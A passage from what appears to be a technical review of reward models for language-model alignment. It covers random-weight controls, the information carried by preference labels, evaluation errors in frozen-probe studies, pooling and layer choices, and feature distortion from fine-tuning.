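| Head on frozen random features | Only the head | How much a frozen readout depends on pretrained features |
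| Random network trained end to end | Every weight | How much a network can learn from comparisons alone |
| Heads on checkpoints saved during pretraining | Only the head, once per checkpoint | When preferences become readable as pretraining proceeds |

A frozen random network still passes on a lot of information about the text. Suppose it gives each token v a random vector e(v), and the hidden state is the average of these vectors over the response. A linear head then computes

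w · h = Σ c(v) (w · e(v))

where c(v) is the share of the response's tokens that are v. Each token has its own weight, w · e(v), so the head can learn that "sorry" tends to lower the score. (With 4,096 entries in w and 128,256 possible tokens, it can't set all the weights independently.) A real transformer mixes the vectors in more complicated ways, but a head on random features would still mostly measure how far word choice can go. Its training problem is convex, so researchers couldn't blame a poor result on a failed training run.

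A fair test is harder when the random network is trained end to end, because fine-tuning recipes make small changes to weights that already work. When Bai and colleagues trained on human comparisons, they used a hundredth of the learning rate for language-model pretraining. With that recipe, a random network might do badly because its weights hardly moved. It would need its own learning rate and probably more passes over the data.

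Training linear reward heads on checkpoints from pretraining could show whether preferences become predictable early, when the model learns grammar, or late, when it learns facts. The comparison would need to include the untrained network at step zero as a baseline.

### Ablations that sound like the control

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states the usual assumption that reward models "always require pretrained large language models". Several papers report reward models "without pretraining", but they use the phrase to mean something other than omitting language-model pretraining.

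*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) added a stage between language-model pretraining and human feedback, in which the network learned from a large set of ready-made comparisons. The experimental arm labeled "No PM pre-training" (PM stands for preference model) skips only this added stage and still starts from a pretrained language model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled up the same idea. They derived 15 million comparisons from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and trained Qwen2.5 models on them. They then fine-tuned these models on three smaller preference datasets, and did the same with Qwen2.5 models that had skipped the StackExchange stage. The table shows averages over eight tests with objectively correct answers:

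| Preference dataset | 7B, stage skipped | 7B, stage included | 72B, stage skipped | 72B, stage included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

At 72 billion parameters, the benefit of the extra stage shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.8 as the final dataset grows. The datasets differ in more than size, but the trend makes sense because earlier training matters less when a network has more comparisons to learn from. The same should hold for language-model pretraining, but the number of comparisons needed to replace it is unknown because every model in the table was pretrained.

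In WorldPM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the StackExchange comparisons failed to generalize to any of the objective tests, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all of them. The comparisons alone were evidently not enough for the small model. But the large model had both more capacity and better pretrained features, and only a test with a randomly initialized 72-billion-parameter network would show which of these mattered.

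The wording is most misleading in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model, which requires no human labels. They call conventional reward models "non-pre-trained" and describe one version of their own as lacking "any pre-training phase". That version skips only the POLAR stage and otherwise uses identical settings, and the main models all start from InternLM2.5, a pretrained language model. When they used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train a chat model, its average benchmark score rose from 56.5 to 63.2 using the reward model with the POLAR stage and to 60.8 using the one without it.

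A scaling experiment in the same paper may come closer to the real control. Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens of POLAR's artificial comparisons. The InternLM2.5 family has no models that small, so these may have started from random weights. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the networks did start from scratch, they learned to recognize a response's source from comparisons alone. However, the supply of artificial labels was almost unlimited, and nobody has that many human preferences.

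### At most one bit per comparison

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit of information. Noise reduces this further. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on HH-RLHF gives an idea of how much. If each side independently picks the better response with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.755. One such label carries

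1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) ≈ 0.20 bits

about which response is better.

Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the 400,000 comparisons in Yang and colleagues' largest run carry at most 50 kilobytes, and WorldPM's 15 million carry less than 2 megabytes. In pretraining, each token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry up to 17 bits. A trillion tokens could thus supply about a million times as much information as all of WorldPM's comparisons. That overstates the difference, because text is partly predictable, but even at one bit per token the ratio would be more than 60,000.

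The Bradley–Terry loss trains the network only to predict a one-bit label, though the two responses in a comparison contain far more information. This may be why adding a language modeling objective helps. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the added stage of preference model pretraining transferred better when the network also learned to predict the text of the better response.

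A randomly initialized network would have to learn a great deal from the little information in preference comparisons. Learning whether each of 50,000 unrelated words makes a response better or worse takes 50,000 bits, which requires at least 250,000 comparisons if each provides 0.2 bits. The network would still have learned nothing about word order, facts or arithmetic.

Pretrained networks need far fewer human labels than randomly initialized ones. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model for cheerful story continuations on 5,000 human choices among four options. Each choice carries at most two bits, so the whole dataset carries at most 10,000. They used the reward model to fine-tune GPT-2, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Using 20,000 choices made little difference. Ten thousand bits are too few to teach a network English, or what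 makes a sentence cheerful, so training must mostly have selected features that GPT-2 already had.

The argument limits how much the labels can specify, but high accuracy may not require much. If one crude rule predicts most choices, a random network could learn it from a few hundred comparisons. Preferring the longer response is an obvious candidate. Early in WorldPM's training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where people preferred the longer response, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. A random reward model should therefore beat chance on many datasets but fall well short where the choice depends on meaning.

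### The closest tests

The closest published test uses a video game rather than text. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in the Xbox game Bleeding Edge. They fine-tuned it on 300 runs in which players reached one of three jump pads. A program then ranked new runs by whether and how quickly the agent reached the preferred pad.

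Jelley and colleagues built one reward model by putting a small network on top of the agent's internal representations. As a control, they gave the small network random projections instead. The learned representations gave higher preference accuracy at every number of comparisons, and exceeded 90% with about 100 comparisons. Accuracy with random projections varied widely between runs.

This supports the view that pretrained representations help, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Its random projections came from a single linear layer, so it removed the transformer as well as the transformer's training. The transformer combines the last 32 time steps, which would help in judging movement even with random weights. The preferences were also free of noise, and the agent had already practiced reaching the pads.

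*Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) applies a stricter version of the control to animal and simulated human movement. It compares pretrained encoders with randomly initialized encoders of the same architecture, using several random seeds. With a linear classifier on top, one pretrained encoder beat its randomly initialized counterpart by 16.2 points on a dataset of mouse behavior but by only 4.3 points on simulated basketball. Because the gap can vary this much for a single architecture, the game result is weak evidence of how large it would be for text.

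*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) kept a transformer's internal layers random and trained only its input embeddings and output layer. The model reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, including modular addition. Training only the embeddings or only the output layer fell short on at least one task. A linear reward head on a frozen random network corresponds to training only the output layer, so it would be at a disadvantage unrelated to language.

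*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) tested ordinary text classification by removing selected weights from a random one-layer network and leaving the others at their random values. The resulting network was 79% as accurate as RoBERTa, a pretrained model, at recognizing duplicate questions and 91% as accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common answer would already achieve a good part of RoBERTa's accuracy. Choosing which weights to remove is also a form of training, so the network was random only in a limited sense.

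### An untrained transformer is not neutral

Random weights also introduce biases. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 random token sequences to untrained networks and recorded each network's top prediction for the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, any given token would be an unbiased network's top prediction about 0.002% of the time. In one untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, the same token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. A different random seed favored a different token, and enough traces of these biases remained after training for Li and colleagues to identify which seed a trained model had started from.

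The effect depends on the architecture. In a small network modeled on LLaMA-2, the most frequent token came up no more than 0.09% of the time. Most current open models resemble LLaMA more than GPT-2, so their untrained versions may be less biased, though Li and colleagues tested only a small LLaMA-style network.

Li and colleagues found that the last token's hidden states in randomly initialized networks point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, which biases the networks toward an arbitrary token. This could also distort a control that trains a reward head on random features. The shared part of the hidden states cancels out when the head compares two responses, leaving a difference vector that may be very small. With an ordinary weight penalty or a short training run, the head could then learn almost nothing, even if the remaining differences contained useful information. Researchers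 would have to rescale the features first and average over several seeds, or they might credit pretraining with an advantage that was partly due to scale.

### What happens when the backbone changes

Without a randomly initialized control, the next best evidence comes from training different pretrained backbones on the same preference data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing the popular Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by a relative 3% to 14%. Scores on many standard benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with quality as a reward model, so backbones that have learned more in general also tend to judge responses better.

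They also compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of training. The later versions come from the Tulu 3 project, which trained the model on example answers, then on preferences with a method called DPO, and finally by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Each version then became a reward model with the same small dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference:

| Last stage before reward training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
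|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Example answers | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Training on example answers added 11.3 points, so some of what is useful in a chat model's backbone comes from training beyond predicting ordinary text. After pretraining alone, the model was barely above chance on Chat Hard. With more comparisons, the reward model might also learn some of what the backbone learned from the example answers. The later declines are less certain, since each overall score has a standard error of about 0.7 points and comes from one training run.

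All 40 models scored roughly 90% to 95% in the Chat category. This might mean that every pretrained model represents conversation well, or that superficial features are enough to identify the preferred response. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, so a control with a randomly initialized network would still be useful.

Ahrabian and colleagues studied pretraining only indirectly, by estimating how familiar each model was with text from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Adding these estimates to a formula that predicts reward-model scores cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. But models in the same family often had the same estimates, so the estimates may have partly served to identify the developer.

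Frozen heads show smaller differences between training stages. Kirin fitted linear probes to three versions of the Ouro model, using an earlier test procedure that cut off some replies. The probes scored 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on the reasoning version and 57.0% on a version with further reinforcement learning. Only the 1.5-point difference between the first and last was statistically significant. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, preference training made probes slightly more accurate for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and hardly changed their accuracy for Llama 3.2. These results fit the idea that pretraining supplies most of the information a linear probe can use. But all the versions had been pretrained, so the same small differences would appear if the probes mainly relied on word choice.

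The clearest evidence that pretraining influences reward scores comes from its unwanted effects. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, before any chat or reward training.

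To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then remained. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. The same number did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

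Reward models trained on identical comparisons therefore still differ, and the difference comes from their backbones. This difference doesn't measure how much pretraining adds to accuracy, because two reward models can disagree about "love" and "freedom" and still rank ordinary answers equally well. One-word answers are also unlike most training pairs, so the comparisons may have done little to correct the backbone's preferences among them. Christian and colleagues used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same low rate as Yang and colleagues. Full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate might remove the inherited values with fewer comparisons.

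## Whether accuracy figures for frozen readouts can be trusted and compared

Researchers have reported accuracies from about 55% to 95% for heads on frozen language models. Part of that range reflects real differences between datasets, since some have much cleaner labels than others. A mistake in the test can change a result by 30 points, whereas the choice of layer, pooling method and head usually changes it by a few.

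Successive versions of Kirin's study of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on HH-RLHF give wrong and then corrected accuracy figures for the same model and data. In the first version, from April 2026, Kirin reported that a small network picked the preferred reply in 95.2% of pairs and a linear probe in 84.5%. In the third version, from November, the same network gets 64.7% and the linear probe 61.5%. A new, simpler nonlinear network gets 64.9%, and always picking the longer reply gets 51.8%.

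### How a 65% readout scored 95%

The network behind the 95.2% reads both replies at once and returns a positive number if it favors the first. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Its score has a content part C, which changes sign when the replies swap places, and an order part O, which doesn't:

score with the preferred reply first = C + O

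score with the preferred reply second = −C + O

O averaged 1.26. If C is −0.4 for some pair, the content part favors the wrong reply, but with the preferred reply first, the score is still 0.86 and the test counts it as correct. When Kirin reran the original test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, the network chose whichever reply came first.

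The remedy is to score every pair in both orders and subtract, which leaves only C. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs for the first version and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two scores, but that check could not detect the problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. An ordinary reward model can't have this fault, because it scores each response without seeing the other.

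The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. Kirin turned each pair into two rows, the difference vector Δ and its mirror image −Δ with the opposite label, then split the rows between training and test sets without keeping pairs together. A linear probe without a constant term gives Δ and −Δ opposite scores, so if it learns to classify Δ correctly in training, it also classifies −Δ correctly in the test. When there are fewer pairs than features, a linear head can fit even random labels, so a test like this could show high accuracy on labels with no pattern.

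The same kind of leak lowered another probe's accuracy to 21.75%, far below chance. This probe labeled single replies as chosen or rejected. In training, it had seen the “partners” of 74% of its test replies, which came from the same conversations but had the opposite labels, so it tended to mislabel those test replies. Kirin at first interpreted the low score as a discovery about how the model stores preferences.

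To prevent leaks, researchers should split the data by the unit that generates the rows, then count the units that appear in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many hidden states from each chain of reasoning and splits the data by question, so no probe is tested on a chain used to train it.

Kirin's second version fixed both mistakes but made the probe look worse than it was. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, and the software cut long conversations off after 384 tokens. That left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs (34 of them had identical texts anyway). Their score difference was exactly zero, and the test counted every zero as an error. Accuracy came out at 56.5%. Half credit for ties, which is what guessing would earn, raises it to 60.6%, and so does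 keeping the end of the conversation instead of the beginning. The 61.5% comes from using only the states after the model's last pass through its layers. (Ouro runs the same 48 layers four times for each token.)

| Mistake | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply always first | 95.2% | 64.7% | Score both orders and subtract |
| Test rows derived from training pairs | 84.5% | 61.5% | Split by pair and count pairs on both sides |
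| Final replies cut off, ties counted as errors | 56.5% | 60.6% | Keep the end of the text, count identical inputs, give ties half credit |

Smaller errors are possible even after these checks. An outside reviewer of a draft of the third version found that three of the four probe fits had stopped before they converged, and that their results depended on how many processor threads the computer used. Because the loss is convex, the head is reproducible, but only if the fit converges. Rerunning the pair-reading network with unchanged weights also changed its choice on 311 of 8,552 pairs and moved its accuracy by about half a point, probably because of rounding in the hidden states. A difference of about half a point between papers therefore means very little.

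### Why a linear probe cannot tell a comparison from two separate scores

Kirin originally argued that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies, not as a property of each, because the probe on differences did much better than the probe on single replies. This argument would have failed even without the leaks, because a linear score for a difference is the difference between two separate scores. A probe on single replies also adds a constant to each score, but the constant cancels when the probe ranks two replies, so each weight vector ranks the replies the same way in both designs. Neither design can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the three score differences always add up to zero.

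Training can still produce different weights, since one probe learns from 32,000 pairs and the other from 64,000 separately labeled replies. The two probes had similar accuracy, at 61.5% and 60.8%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.2 to 1.7 points.

Kirin trained two nonlinear networks to test whether scoring replies separately reduces accuracy. The network that scores each reply separately reached 64.9%, and the one that reads both together reached 65.6%. The interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, and Kirin counts the result as unresolved under a rule fixed in advance. Still, scoring replies separately on these features probably loses no more than about 1.4 points of accuracy, the upper end of the interval.

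Readers comparing papers should also check whether an accuracy refers to pairs or to single replies. The single-reply probe ranks 60.8% of pairs correctly but labels only 54.9% of individual replies correctly. Whether a reply was chosen depends on the other reply in the pair, which the probe is not given.

### How much room there is above 65%

The table lists these figures with others for HH-RLHF and for rm-static, which is derived from the same source. The 70.2% figure is for the conventional reward model in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), and the 68.4% figure is for a model that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned.

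| Method | Agreement with annotators' choices |
|---|---|
| Picking the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Linear probe on frozen Ouro-2.6B | 61.5% |
| Anthropic's researchers | about 63% |
| Small nonlinear network on frozen Ouro-2.6B | 64.9% |
| Fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (rm-static) | 68.4% |
| Conventional reward model, trained on all the data | 70.2% |
| Estimate for a perfect judge | about 75% |

The fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which is close to Ouro in size, scores about seven points higher than the linear probe and 3.5 points higher than the small network. These gaps are approximate because the test pairs and the amounts of training data differ.

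The last row is calculated from the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If both groups are equally accurate and make independent errors, their labels are right about 75.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would match them that often. The measurement used only about 320 examples, so the 63% is uncertain by about five points either way, and the estimate for a perfect judge ranges from roughly 70% to 80%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that those examples were harder than average, because their reward models scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

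The assumption of independent errors is doubtful as well. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A reward model can learn this preference and match the labels more often than a perfect judge would. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two other preference datasets was systematically skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So some of the possible accuracy gain above 65% may come from reproducing annotators' shared mistakes, which a developer would rather avoid.

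Even a rough ceiling on accuracy is useful for spotting errors. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF's labels matched only about 75% of them. A frozen readout that matches 95% on new pairs would have to predict the annotators' mistakes as well as their preferences. Kirin's first version compared the readout's 95.2% with reward models at 72% to 75% and concluded that the readout was better, but a faulty test was the more likely explanation.

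Differences in label quality probably account for most of the real variation in accuracy between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 39.0% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Where figures exist, heads on frozen models are more accurate on datasets with fewer flagged samples. They reach 60% to 65% on HH-RLHF, and SparseRM's control head reached 94.7% on SafeRLHF.

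These percentages are not error rates, because Cleanlab relies on a trained model's predictions and so flags pairs that are hard to predict as well as mislabeled ones. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, no reward model could match more than 61% of them on new pairs, but fine-tuned models match about 70%.

Annotators also disagree on preference datasets other than HH-RLHF. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports diverging preferences on about 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, each of which four people judged. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority of three labelers instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Test sets labeled this way would make it easier to tell a good readout from a mediocre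 one.

### Layer, pooling and type of head

A head takes one vector per response, which can be computed from a few hundred token vectors in several ways. Kirin's probes average up to the last 384 token vectors, which often cover much of the conversation that both replies share. The usual alternative is to use only the last token's vector.

The choice of pooling method can matter more than the model under study. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares two models that judge whether a solution is correct, one that reads in both directions and one that reads left to right. With averaging, the left-to-right model had a ROC-AUC (the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one) of 0.615, compared with 0.776 for the other. Retraining the left-to-right model to use its last token raised its score to 0.727. This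 removed about 70% of the gap, so most of the difference came from pooling rather than reading direction.

Other results also favor the last token. *ReLope* (2026) reports that it was the best fixed choice across positions and layers in frozen models that process images and text, again for predicting correctness. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* compares pooling methods for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness data. Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens did worst. Reading an end-of-sequence marker added after the text did clearly worse than reading the text's own last token, perhaps because LLaMA had never seen that marker in pretraining. (For ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues combined the end-of-turn state with the average over the answer.) Kirin's 61.5% may therefore understate the accuracy a linear head can reach on Ouro, but nobody has tested this by fitting a last-token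 probe to the same pairs.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, varied layer, pooling and head separately. They predicted how often Qwen3-4B would solve a mathematics problem, using its hidden states and the entropy (uncertainty) of its token predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.822 when they averaged over the last five tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, 0.834 for the last ten and 0.833 for the last fifteen. These windows all lie close to the end, so the result doesn't conflict with the large loss from averaging over a whole solution.

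The choice of layer hardly mattered either, with correlations ranging from 0.807 at layer 1 to 0.834 at layer 19. But the entropy features may have made up for poor layers, since they reach 0.780 alone and appear to have stayed in the input throughout. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, where the head's only input was hidden states, moving it from the last layer to an earlier one gained up to 5.8 points. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), responses with the same preference label are more similar to each other than responses with different labels, and the gap widens with depth, which gives some reason to prefer deeper layers. Researchers need to choose the layer on separate validation data, or the test score will be too high.

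More complicated heads help in some experiments and hurt in others. Kirin's nonlinear network beat a linear probe by 2.3 points when both used the same 512 compressed features. Choi and colleagues compared seven multilayer networks with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Ridge had a correlation of 0.834 and the networks between 0.754 and 0.814, although the best network had a slightly smaller average error than ridge (0.117 compared with 0.124). The results may differ because Kirin had 32,000 pairs, while Choi and colleagues used 4,096 examples in their main tests of value prediction.

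HH-RLHF may also suit nonlinear heads because it combines two conflicting tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a linear head has one set of weights for both. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) fine-tuned small models on each half of the dataset. On an easy set of ordinary chat comparisons, the models trained on helpfulness were right 87.4% of the time, while those trained on harmlessness were right 17.8% of the time, far below chance.

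When the backbone trains along with the head, the type of head matters less. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, introduced Direct Preference Heads, which let a language model score its own candidate answers. They trained a 551-million-parameter model with a linear head of 1,536 weights and with a nonlinear head of 19 million. Across three groups of language tasks and two loss functions, the nonlinear head scored between 1.0 point lower and 1.9 points higher than the linear one. This comparison is weak evidence about frozen models, because a backbone that is being trained can adapt its features to a simple head.

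### What a probe might be reading

An accuracy of 61.5% shows that the hidden states contain something correlated with people's choices, but that could be a single property such as fluency or tone. If the preferred reply were also the more fluent one in 61.5% of pairs, a probe that detected only fluency would score just as well. The lower the accuracy, the more properties could each explain all of it.

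In Kirin, a regression on reply length and the size of the hidden-state vectors reached 52.9% accuracy, 8.6 points below the linear probe, so these two properties alone don't explain the probe's result. Length could still contribute less directly, for instance if people like long answers to harmless questions and short refusals of harmful ones. Comparing only replies of equal length would test for that. Fluency and tone need separate tests, such as editing one property of a reply while keeping the rest the same. A control with random weights would show how accurate a probe can be using word choice alone.

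A reward model can rely on information in the backbone's activations that only the head uses. The larger claim that a pretrained model already judges answers the way people do depends on whether the backbone uses that information too. A probe can't establish this, because it may read information that the backbone doesn't use.

Testing whether a network uses information means changing its internal states and measuring the effect. Tanwar and Atanasova set the most active 10% of neurons in their fine-tuned reward models to zero. In the harmlessness models, average accuracy on safety tasks fell by 12 points, while accuracy on helpfulness tasks rose slightly. In the helpfulness models, accuracy on helpfulness tasks fell by 7 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead adds information, by copying hidden states from a run in which the model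 reasoned step by step into a run in which it answered directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of these states, on average, led the model to the right answer.

A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović froze Qwen1.5-1.8B and trained only a nonlinear head to pick the right answers in RACE, a reading-comprehension test. The head scored 46.6%, but choosing the answer to which the same frozen model gave the highest probability scored 68.1%. They conclude that the frozen states lack rich enough features for this kind of task. The final token's state may lack them even though the model scored well by probability, because that method draws on every token of the answer. But the head may instead not have finished learning. They also found that heads learn more slowly on a frozen backbone, and they trained this one at a peak learning rate of 0.000003, less than a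 third of the already low rate that Yang and colleagues used.

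## Which approach holds up on unfamiliar prompts and preference datasets

A deployed reward model has to score prompts and answers unlike those in its training data. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on new pairs from the training source, but freezing the backbone could still do better on other data. Freezing preserves the features learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning might degrade some that are useful for texts the preference data doesn't cover.

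The best-known argument that full fine-tuning can hurt performance on unfamiliar data comes from image classification. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on ten tests whose images differed from the training images. On images from the training source, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probes 82.9%. On the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probes 66.2%.

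### How fine-tuning can distort good features

A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose each answer has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and its true reward is 4x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is exactly the right feature apart from its scale. A head v turns it into a score:

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The training data has a single answer, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a true reward of 4. The loss is the squared error, and the untrained head starts at v = 1.

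Training a linear probe changes only v, which has to reach 4 to fit the training answer. The score is then 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is right for every answer, even though x₂ never varied in the training data.

Fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together. If e = 4 − vb₁ is the error, one step of gradient descent changes

- v in proportion to e · b₁,
- b₁ in proportion to e · v · x₁,
- b₂ in proportion to e · v · x₂, which is zero.

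The untrained head makes the initial error large (e = 3), so the feature gets a large correction. Since v and b₁ start equal and receive equal updates, a step size of 0.1 takes both from 1 to 1.3, 1.6 and 1.83. They settle at 2, where the training answer gets its correct score of 2 × 2 = 4. But b₂ is still 1, so the score is now 4x₁ + 2x₂.

| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Score for x = (1, 0) | Score for x = (0, 1.5) |
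|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning from an untrained head | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| True reward | | | | 4 | 6 |

The fine-tuned model fits its training data perfectly and still ranks these two answers the wrong way round. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training enlarged the part of the feature that the data covers, the head settled at a value that suits the enlarged part, and that value is too small for the part that didn't change. (Two answers that differ only in x₂ would still come out in the right order, so distortion may harm a reward model's rankings less than its scores.)

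The remedy is to train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head has already reached 4 when the second stage begins, so the error is zero and fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. On the image tests, this two-stage method averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone.

### What the theorem assumes

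Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for scores of the form v · Bx, where the matrix B turns d inputs into k features. They assume squared error and infinitely small training steps. The training inputs must span fewer than d − k directions, the unfamiliar inputs must reach the missing ones, and the pretrained features must respond to those directions too. The expected squared error L on unfamiliar data then obeys, at every moment of fine-tuning,

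√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is the mean square of the unfamiliar data along its weakest direction, cos θ measures the overlap between the pretrained features and the missing directions, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one. w* is the true reward's weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. Because the bound holds throughout training, stopping early doesn't avoid the damage. A companion result shows that as ε approaches zero, the probe's error becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's.

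The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are almost perfect. For a head that starts at zero, the first term in the brackets can't exceed 1/√k, which is 0.022 for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The theorem therefore guarantees damage only if ε, which can be as large as about 1.41, is below 0.022. Frozen heads score several points lower than fine-tuned models even on familiar preference pairs, so language models' features seem unlikely to be that close to perfect.

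The comparison with probes also assumes that the same true reward applies to familiar and unfamiliar data. That assumption can be false for two preference datasets, because their annotators may have had different instructions or tastes. If a reward model has learned one group's preferences, preserving the features can't help it predict another group's different preferences.

When Kumar and colleagues tested cases where their conditions fail, fine-tuning beat the probe. It won by 71% to 66% on unfamiliar images with a weaker pretrained network, and by 92.3% to 82.7% when the new images came from a very similar source. Their measurements of the features fit the theory less well. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images 89% as far as those of familiar ones, whereas in the theory's linear model, features don't move at all in directions the training data doesn't cover.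 Something besides uneven movement probably contributed to the lower accuracy. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* examines another possible cause, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, which in a reward model could easily be length.

### Whether reward models show the effect

Evidence of feature distortion in reward models is limited. The frozen head had a noticeable lead over the LoRA model in only one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, on HHH-Alignment after training on 8,000 pairs, and that lead was within sampling error. With 40,000 pairs or more, the LoRA model was ahead on both outside test sets. Fine-tuning therefore risks distorting a reward model's features but does not always do so.

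According to the theory, how well full fine-tuning holds up on unfamiliar data depends on how much of that data's variation the training set covers. Small training sets don't explain why the linear probes did better on images, since those sets ranged from 20,000 examples to over a million. A set of sketches leaves out most of what distinguishes photographs, whereas Unified-Feedback is a broad collection, so 400,000 pairs from it may leave little variation uncovered. Full fine-tuning should be riskier for a reward model trained on a narrow dataset.

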